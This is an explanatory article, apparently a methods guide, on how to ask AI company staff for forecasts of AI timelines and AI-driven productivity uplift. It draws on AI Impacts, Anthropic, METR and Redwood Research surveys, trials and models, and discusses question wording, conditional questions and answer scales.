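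If there is time for only one question format, asking company staff how likely an event is by a fixed year is usually better than asking by what year it is 50% likely. Interviewers can apply the Brier score directly to a probability for a set date. The fixed-year format also works for someone who thinks there is only a 40% chance that the event will ever happen, who could not honestly name a 50% year and would either skip the question or invent a distant date. The chosen year gives staff a hint of what the interviewer considers plausible, so it helps to ask about two or three different years.

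A single median year also hides how unsure people are and may lead readers to plan around one date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead. In its example, which combines the answers about tasks and occupations, experts think it unlikely (20%) that full automation will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103, 55 years later.

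### Every task against every occupation

AI Impacts' other experiment produced a much larger effect. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

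Researchers gave much later dates when asked about automating all occupations than when asked about automating all tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, with 2,778 respondents. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. These forecasts are inconsistent because occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation can't come later than HLMI.

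The gap remained in the next round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098.

| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
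| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date came forward by five years between the last two rounds, which supports headlines about shrinking timelines. But replacing "task" with "occupation" in the 2024 round moved the date by 56 years. If a study finds that insiders expect AI 20 years sooner than academics, but the two groups answered differently worded questions, the wording alone could account for the gap.

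Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Part of it may come from what the respondents had just been thinking about. Those who forecast full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, which brings hard cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and a computer scientist may picture mostly work done on a computer. If this explanation is right, the interviewer should give respondents a concrete list of tasks that includes some that seem hard to automate.

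Even the same label can cover different events. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Its respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' recent dates are close to 2040–2050, but for a much harder achievement. Someone who compared only the dates would conclude that expectations had hardly changed.

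The 2024 survey is weaker evidence about frontier developers than its size suggests. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at those venues. The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared, which is a long time in this field. The lesson about wording should stay useful for longer than the forecast dates, though wording may have less effect on staff who argue about these definitions at work.

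Forecasts about smaller tasks are easier to settle. The 2023 respondents gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI building a payment processing site from scratch without help. An interviewer can check that milestone by asking an AI to build such a site. But these milestones don't add up to a job. In 2026, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 users of its model Claude what share of their tasks AI could already handle. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 14% put the share at 60–90%, and about 4% thought Claude could do their entire job. The article points out that work is usually more than a collection of tasks, particularly because people carry knowledge from one task to the next. Someone who says AI can handle 80% of their tasks may think the company employs them for the other 20%.

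### What AI could do and what companies will use it for

A company can still employ people for a job that a model is able to do, because the law requires a human signature, customers prefer a person, or nobody has reorganised the work. Forecasting what models will be able to do therefore takes different knowledge from forecasting how they will be used. AI researchers may be well placed to forecast ability, but someone who has watched a hospital install new software, for example, may be better at forecasting use.

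Readers confuse feasibility with adoption even when the questionnaire separates them. In both of its definitions, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the full automation date as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey asked only about feasibility, although a deployment requirement would explain why the date is so much later. Some respondents may have made the same mistake despite the instruction.

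The safest approach is to ask in separate questions whether AI could do a task and whether people will use it for that task, and to explain the difference each time. "Could AI do this by 2030, whether or not anyone uses it for this?" makes little sense to a respondent who doesn't realise that a question about use comes next. Respondents who are told at the start to expect both questions are less likely to let doubts about adoption affect their answers about ability.

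### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey for Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) used separate questions for what AI can do, whether organisations adopt it, how independently it works, how much time it saves and whether people who lose their jobs find new ones. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, from every department, from 9 to 12 August. Most of the questions were the same for both groups.

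To give their views on AI's abilities, respondents saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the full report, explains that this meant when AI would be technically capable of the task, whether or not companies would use it. 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

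Respondents were also asked what percentage of their own working hours AI could cover by 2030. The average answer was 75% among staff and 28% among US workers. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

Anthropic staff and the US public agreed much more about what AI can do now than about what it will do later. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. About nine in ten staff and 38% of the public thought it would be able to in 2027. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults said AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff for any task.

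TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about the present. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because staff who have watched several unreleased models arrive in succession know something about the speed of progress that a judgement about today wouldn't reveal. Two groups can also reach the same percentage for different reasons. A member of the public may say "already" because of a news story, and an engineer because of last week's work.

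Differences in jobs and in experience with AI explain some of the gap, but apparently not most of it. Americans in computing, engineering and science thought AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, and those among them who used AI regularly said 40%. That is 12 points above the average US worker's estimate and 35 below that of Anthropic's staff. The survey doesn't show whether the rest of the gap comes from better information, self-selection, commercial interest or daily work in a company built around its own model, and it won't be clear which group is right until 2030.

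Several differences in how the surveys worked also affect the comparison:

- The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis left them out. Staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. Counted among everyone who saw the question, the 39% would be somewhere between 31% and 34%.
- Morning Consult's respondents had signed up for an online panel, and the results were weighted to match the US population. Anthropic didn't weight its staff's answers.
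- Employees were answering a poll run by their employer, which sells the technology in question.

When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the Nobel figure had risen from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than two points with samples this large, so either opinion shifted in a month or the panel is less stable than its size suggests.

The Nobel question doesn't pass the clairvoyant test either. Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery, and the wording doesn't specify how much help from human scientists an AI may have. The 91% is the share of employees who expected it, not a probability. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say they expected it, and the result would be 100%.

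News reports changed the meaning further. Staff said that AI would be *able* to make such a discovery, but NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* opens by saying that they expect AI to make one. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* says staff think AI will replace most of their work, but the survey was about what AI could do. The staff evidently distinguish the two, because 95% of them expected Anthropic to employ more people in a year. Anyone publishing insiders' forecasts should put the full question next to the number.

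### Conditional questions

"How likely is it that AI research will speed up threefold by 2029?" combines uncertainty about how good AI will become at research with uncertainty about how much that would speed research up. Interviewers can separate the two with a conditional question, in which the respondent supposes that AI has reached a stated level and then judges how much faster research would go.

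METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy). Respondents forecast growth in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew by a factor of *g* each year in the earlier period, the threshold is g⁶ over two years, or an average of g³ a year.

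The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Respondents then had to suppose that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives the superforecasters' 18% as the pilot's conditional estimate.

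Most of the difference between the groups disappeared, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable, not about what would happen if it did. With only 18 participants this is weak evidence, and METR calls the results suggestive. The experts also weren't a panel of frontier company staff, and only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning.

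Conditional answers are also a way of checking whether someone is consistent. Call the speed-up *A* and the supposed test result *C*. Then:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a person gives the speed-up an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if AI passes the test. Even if they think a speed-up is impossible without a pass, they can't consistently give the pass more than a 44% chance (0.08 / 0.18). If they say 70%, at least one of the three answers has to change. The check works on one person's answers but not on group medians, which needn't be consistent in this way. The interviewer also has to ask how likely the condition is, which is easy to forget.

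A conditional question reveals little if respondents already expect the condition to be met. METR also asked respondents to suppose that AI had beaten human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. This barely changed the forecasts, because many respondents thought it would happen by 2027 anyway. A useful condition is one that the respondent considers uncertain and that would change their answer.

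The dates in a conditional question need as much care as the condition. If AI reaches the required level late in 2027, a two-year period that starts then will end after the 2029 deadline. An expert who was sure a speed-up would follow might still give a low probability because the deadline comes too soon. Setting the deadline as "within three years of the test" would avoid this.

METR and its partners worked hard on the definitions, but the written reasons suggested that some respondents still understood them differently. Experts mostly took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. Even someone who knew the future might struggle to answer a question about effective compute, because comparing two very different models depends on the judgement of an imaginary panel of experts. An interviewer who collects reasons as well as numbers can at least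 find out which event each person had in mind.

Adding a condition to a question doesn't always bring forecasts closer together. METR found that the two groups' forecasts of extreme effects on society remained far apart even when they assumed a tenfold speed-up. In a larger study, summarised in the investment newsletter klementoninvesting's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even under rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders typically expected US growth of more than 4% a year. They disagree with the economists about how an economy responds to AI, and watching more models at work would do little to settle that.

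The same study shows why interviewers should ask directly about the outcome they care about. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers about AI into Anthropic's economic model and calculated the growth those answers implied for 2030, instead of asking for a growth forecast. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. These figures depend on the model as much as on the respondents, some of whom would probably have been very surprised by the growth rate attributed to them.

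Conditional questions also make it easier for staff at frontier developers to keep secrets. An employee who knows that an unreleased model has passed a test can say what they think would follow if a model passed it, without revealing that one already has.

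## Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work

When an engineer says that AI makes them four times as productive, researchers can already check the claim by timing tasks, counting code and tracking how fast the company's models improve. Forecasts about 2030 will take years to resolve. Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a worker's or a company's output, are therefore the best test of how well insiders' judgements match measurements. So far the match is poor. People seem to overestimate their gains, but much of the mismatch arises because interviewers ask about "productivity" without defining it.

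### What "four times as productive" can mean

An employee who says "4x" could have any of these quantities in mind:

| Quantity | What the respondent has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed uplift | How many times longer the tasks would take without AI |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable their work is than what they would have produced in the same time without AI |
| Serial labour acceleration | The factor X at which the company would do equally well if everyone worked X times faster, but without AI |
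| Parallel labour acceleration | The factor X at which the company would do equally well with X times as many similar people, but without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | The percentage of tasks, or of lines of code, that AI completes |

An example from METR shows how much speed uplift and value uplift can differ. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't help with, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so the speed uplift is 3.9x. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and they are no faster on the tasks they would have done anyway. If the website is worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, the value uplift is 1.1x.

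All three figures are correct. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them quick, and so report a speedup closer to 3.9x than to 1.1x.

Redwood Research distinguishes the two kinds of labour acceleration because extra people are much less useful than faster people. Ten researchers have to brief each other, divide up the work and sometimes wait for one another to finish a step, while a single researcher working ten times faster doesn't. Serial acceleration covers everything employees do, including meetings, thinking and writing, so a large speed-up in coding alone won't produce a large value of X.

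The share of work done by AI is the easiest of the five to misread. One such figure is Anthropic's estimate, mentioned in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. AI doing 90% of the work lets people get through ten times as much only if that 90% was as time-consuming as the rest, people would have done all of it anyway, and explaining the tasks to the AI and checking the results takes no time. Redwood thinks that AI doing 90% of the work could be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

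### Converting 4x into faster AI progress

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff estimated their productivity uplift from AI at about 4x. METR notes that this figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic wrote in the same system card that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times more uplift than the company observed.

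Redwood worked out what would follow if the 4x were a serial labour acceleration. Its model has two inputs to AI research, labour and the computing power used for experiments. If both grow by a factor of X, research goes X times faster. If only labour grows, the gain is smaller, because faster researchers still have the same number of chips to run experiments on:

research speed = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing)^0.45

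If computing power is held constant, a labour acceleration of 4x makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. But Redwood attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to research, and the other third to using more computing power to train each model, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times faster.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess. Redwood calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

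| Exponent on labour | Research speed at 4x | Overall AI progress at 4x | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a "dramatic acceleration" that calls for more safeguards or analysis. A true 4x speedup would exceed that threshold if the exponent were 0.7 but fall well short if it were 0.3. A better survey wouldn't settle which exponent is right, because no employee can observe it directly. An interviewer could still gather evidence about it by asking research managers, for example, how much a team's output would fall with half as many people and the same number of chips.

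Anthropic's claim implies that doubling progress would require staff to report a speedup of about 40x. In Redwood's model that requires an exponent of about 0.25, just below the range Redwood considers plausible. Redwood was sceptical, and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it. Redwood also suggested that the poll might mostly have captured "vibes", in which case an answer of 40x needn't correspond to any particular quantity.

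Redwood didn't believe that Anthropic's 4x figure was a serial acceleration. With low confidence, it guessed that the serial acceleration was 1.55x for the company as a whole and 1.75x for research engineering, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. A serial acceleration of 1.55x speeds up overall progress by less than a fifth. If Redwood had believed the 4x figure, it would have cut its median forecast for the automation of coding from four years away to 1.3 years away. It complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people spent answering it.

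### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR designed its 2026 survey to separate speed from value. One question asked about speed, and three asked about value in different ways:

- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
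- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI

The months question is a personal version of serial labour acceleration, and the copies question is a personal version of parallel labour acceleration. METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This definition leaves a lot to the respondent's judgement but is closer to what a company wants to know.

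The median speed uplift was 3x, while the median value uplift was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed uplift to be higher, because people are tempted to take on tasks that AI has made quick but that don't matter much. It was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Other results were harder to explain. METR wrote the months and fraction questions so that their answers would match. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. But the answers differed by a meaningful amount. METR also expected people to need more copies than months, because people working in parallel waste some effort, but it didn't clearly find this. Respondents disagreed about which version was the most intuitive. An interviewer who uses only one of these questions should not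 read much into the difference between 1.4x and 2x.

METR also gave respondents penalty points for inconsistent answers, such as months and copies that differed by a factor of three, or more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind. It removed only 10 of 359 responses for having too many points, but about two thirds of respondents had at least one. The most common problem was reporting activities that added up to 150% or more of working time. People who can't accurately report how they spent the past week are unlikely to be precise about what it would have been like without AI.

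Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of AI agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. Asking to see the work takes little effort, and interviewers inside a company could do it far more often than METR.

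METR suggests that its own staff may have given the lowest estimates because their work is different, or because they have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most, rather than because they knew about its earlier findings. The lowest answers in a survey are therefore not necessarily the most honest.

METR also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this evidence weak, although in principle a question about money makes people think harder than one about multipliers. The answers varied enormously, with some above 100% of salary, and METR had to use Claude to estimate the salaries. Employees are also poorly placed to put a price on the tools, since most of the benefit goes to their employer. METR would like to ask employers instead, or to take the tools away from some respondents for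 a month so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Survey respondents recalled a value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025. METR was running a randomised trial at the time, and it measured something quite different.

From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is out of date as a measurement of AI. It still matters for interviewers because METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

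The trial offers no obvious way to discount other self-reports, though readers sometimes use it for that. The developers said 1.2x when the truth was about 0.84x, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by that factor gives 2.8x, while subtracting the 40 percentage points by which the developers were wrong gives 3.6x. The error could also be much larger or smaller when AI really does help, and the trial can't show which. A trial of sixteen people using early 2025 tools is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to correct them.

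METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the gain, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

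Some developers refused to take part in the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

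The trial had other weaknesses. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the AI was running. Some said the quality of their work, such as how much documentation or testing they included, depended on whether they could use AI, so the finished tasks weren't always equivalent.

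Frontier developers' staff would probably be even less willing to give up AI, and their employers would lose more by making them do so. METR has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning people rather than individual tasks to the condition without AI. The last option stops people from holding back tasks but makes them more likely to refuse to take part.

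### Estimating uplift from transcripts and code

Companies can also estimate the speedup from records of their staff's work. METR (2026) tried estimating time savings from transcripts of people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The estimate is the time the task would have taken without AI, divided by the time it took with AI. METR worked out how long people spent from the messages they typed. This is harder when someone has the tool start further sessions, because messages written by a model can look like messages from a person. However, a check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

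Transcripts don't depend on anybody's memory, but the time savings they show include tasks nobody would have done by hand. You need an interview to find out which tasks those were. Anthropic's 2025 study of its engineers combined a survey, interviews and usage records. With all three, researchers can compare a person's claims with their usage records and ask them about any differences.

Code volume is another alternative to self-report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July 2026 note, Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how large the true gain could be. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

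Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, if a researcher spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and AI now lets them produce M times as much code but doesn't help with anything else, their uplift is M^β. A researcher who spent half their time coding and now produces 8 times as much code has an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

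It would be natural to object that eight times as much code is useless if the other half of the job can't keep up. Kwa's answer is that researchers choose how to spend their time, so the volume of code already says something about how useful they find it. If extra code were nearly useless without more planning, they would cut back on coding, and the total could only have reached 8x if AI made each hour of coding enormously faster. If code could easily stand in for the rest of their work, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up would be enough. The uplift comes out about the same in both cases:

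| How well code substitutes for other work (elasticity) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Very well (3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

This is partly luck, since the result is most stable when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. The result is also much less stable than the table suggests, because Kwa fixed β at 0.5 throughout while admitting substantial uncertainty about it. The simple formula gives 1.9x with β at 0.3 and 4.3x with β at 0.7. But interviewers can ask staff about β. "What share of your time did you spend writing code before you had AI tools, and what share do you spend on it now?" is a far easier question than "How productive are you?", and the answer to its second half would show which row of the table applies.

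Kwa lists three plausible reasons the true uplift could still be below 2x. First, AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Using 1.83 as a rough middle value, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Second, researchers may write a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that diagrams the tasks in a project. Third, they may spend more time coding than is good for their research, because coding has become more fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2x, and settles on about 2.5x from coding tools alone.

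Converting this figure into faster progress requires the same care as with the poll. Kwa applies Redwood's exponent of 0.55 and concludes that doubling the speed of research takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. Redwood's own figure is higher, at 5.3x, only because it is for doubling AI progress as a whole, including the third that comes from larger training runs.

### 12x in the polls and 1.9x on benchmarks

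METR had far better data for its assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Over 11 weeks it combined about 15 staff interviews and internal surveys with benchmark scores, headcounts and figures on computing, though Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead gives 12x as the highest staff estimate, which would be much less remarkable.

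Even a true average could mislead. If eight people say 5x and two say 40x, the mean is 12x, though nobody gave an answer near 12. In a milder case, an earlier Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2x among heavy users of AI and a mean of more than 3x, which wunan discusses in a post on the forum LessWrong.

METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the result, which Mowshowitz quotes, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

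METR's 1.9x estimate depends on several choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had published in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

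METR described the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company speeding up. In the spring it had criticised a small Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026). METR found the interviews and surveys "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Staff also told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers instead of doing research independently, which no benchmark would have shown.

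Redwood's formula gives a rough estimate of the gap between the polls and the benchmarks. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times faster. With an exponent of 0.55, that requires a serial labour acceleration of about 3.8x, a third of what staff reported. An exponent of 0.7 requires 2.8x, and an exponent of 0.3 requires 11.5x, which almost matches the polls.

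The comparison is also a little unfair to the staff. They compared October 2026 with having no AI, whereas METR compared the past year with a period when Anthropic already had some help from AI. The 1.9x is also an average over a year in which the tools kept improving, so the acceleration was probably higher by the end. The polls still probably overstate the serial acceleration, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

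The assessment also counted against low estimates. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Staff who said 4x in the spring were probably wrong about the number but right that the effect was large. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, as saying, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

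### How a person can be 12 times faster and a company only twice as fast

A research project might need six weeks of coding, four weeks of waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and two weeks of meetings and decisions. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, an engineer who answers "12x" is right about their own part of the project. But the whole project still takes six and a half weeks instead of 12, which makes it 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take six weeks, so faster coding could at most double the project's speed.

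People are especially likely to report the speedup in their own part of the work just after a new model arrives. They remember the tasks that used to take most of the week and now take an afternoon. They have had less time to notice that they now spend the week on other work that the model doesn't speed up.

The company's overall progress also speeds up less than its individual projects do. If its research goes 1.8 times faster, and research accounts for two thirds of progress, its models improve about 1.6 times faster. Some of the extra work will be like the academic's website, and some will duplicate another team's work.

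But the project example understates what a company can do once coding is fast. It can move engineers to whatever is now slowing the work, test ideas at a smaller scale before using scarce computing on them, or write software that uses its chips more efficiently. A delay that looks fixed now may shrink over the next year. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress from continuing over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

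### Questions that staff can answer

METR advises companies to define the central question more carefully, to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey enough people. It would also like them all to ask the same questions, since nobody can compare a Slack poll at one company with an interview study at another. METR's own survey was too long, and many respondents complained of fatigue, so a company should not include every version of the question.

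An individual engineer can reasonably estimate their own value uplift, but has little basis for estimating the serial acceleration of the whole company. That depends on how many experiments were waiting for chips, which projects finished early and what other teams did with the time they saved. Those questions are better put to people who plan projects or allocate computing. An interviewer could ask a research manager:

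> Think of the last project your team finished. How many weeks did it take? If nobody at the company had been able to use AI tools, but everything else had been the same, including the team's computing budget, how many weeks would it have taken to reach an equally useful result?

This question gives the speed-up for one whole project, including the waiting. It also specifies the comparison, which many surveys leave open. "Without AI" could mean without the newest model, without AI agents, or with only tools from 2020 or earlier. The manager may still misjudge what would have happened, but the interviewer can check how many weeks the project took, ask a second person who worked on it, and look at how long similar projects took a few years ago.

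It is also worth asking what people did with the time they saved. If an engineer reports saving 20 hours a week, the interviewer can ask what they have finished that they would otherwise have dropped, and whether anyone else uses it. An engineer who struggles to name anything may have a high speed uplift but a value uplift close to 1x.

Surveying the same people again allows another check. METR's respondents put their value uplift at 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. If they report 2.5x then, their forecasts will have matched their later estimates, although both could be inflated by the same amount. If they report 2x again but remember 2026 as 1.5x, that would suggest they are describing a feeling of steady improvement rather than a quantity they can track.

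## Choosing the answer scale: percentages, bins and ranges

An engineer who expects AI to double their output next year may be nearly certain of that figure, or may think anything from 1.2x to 6x is possible. The answer scale determines whether the interviewer finds out which. The scale can also change the answer. One group of MBA students gave an event a 30% chance on one scale, while a second group gave the same event 60% on another.

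### Six ways to record an answer

| Format | How the interviewer asks | What the analyst gets | Where it suits an interview of under an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free percentage | "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this happens by the end of 2028?" | One number per event | Most yes-or-no events |
| Fixed bins | "Which of these ranges contains your probability?" | A lower and an upper limit | Quick or sensitive questions |
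| Verbal label | "Is this unlikely, about even or likely?" | A rough ranking | Opening a topic before asking for a number |
| Odds | "How many to one against?" | A probability after conversion (99 to 1 against is 1%) | Rare events, with people who are used to odds |
| Quantiles | "What figure is so low that the truth has only a 10% chance of being lower?" Then the same for 50% and 90% | Three points on a distribution | One or two important quantities |
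| Chips and bins ("roulette") | "Spread these 20 chips, worth 5% each, over the ranges" | A histogram | One important quantity, in person or on a shared screen |

Once the event is clear, interviewees need only seconds to give a percentage of their own choosing. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces a good example from October 2005. The organisers of a meeting on bird flu asked experts how likely the virus was to become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, with "efficient" defined as able to spread through at least two generations of human infections.

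An interviewer can offer ranges of probability and ask the respondent to tick the one that contains theirs, or divide a quantity, such as a date, into bins and ask how likely each bin is. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* calls the second approach a fixed interval method. With quantiles, the interviewer instead fixes the probabilities and the expert supplies the values.

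Three quantiles show how unsure someone is, but they don't determine the chance of every outcome. If a manager's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for next year's uplift are 1.5x, 2x and 4x, the chance of more than 5x could be anything from zero to 10%. An analyst who draws a smooth curve through the three points is guessing at that chance, so an interviewer who cares about 5x should ask about it directly. The interviewer also needs to state the percentages explicitly. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found several medical studies that asked for "plausible" upper and lower limits, which one expert could take to cover 80% of the possibilities and another 99%. Clear percentages don't stop experts making their ranges too narrow, so the interviewer has to address that during the conversation.

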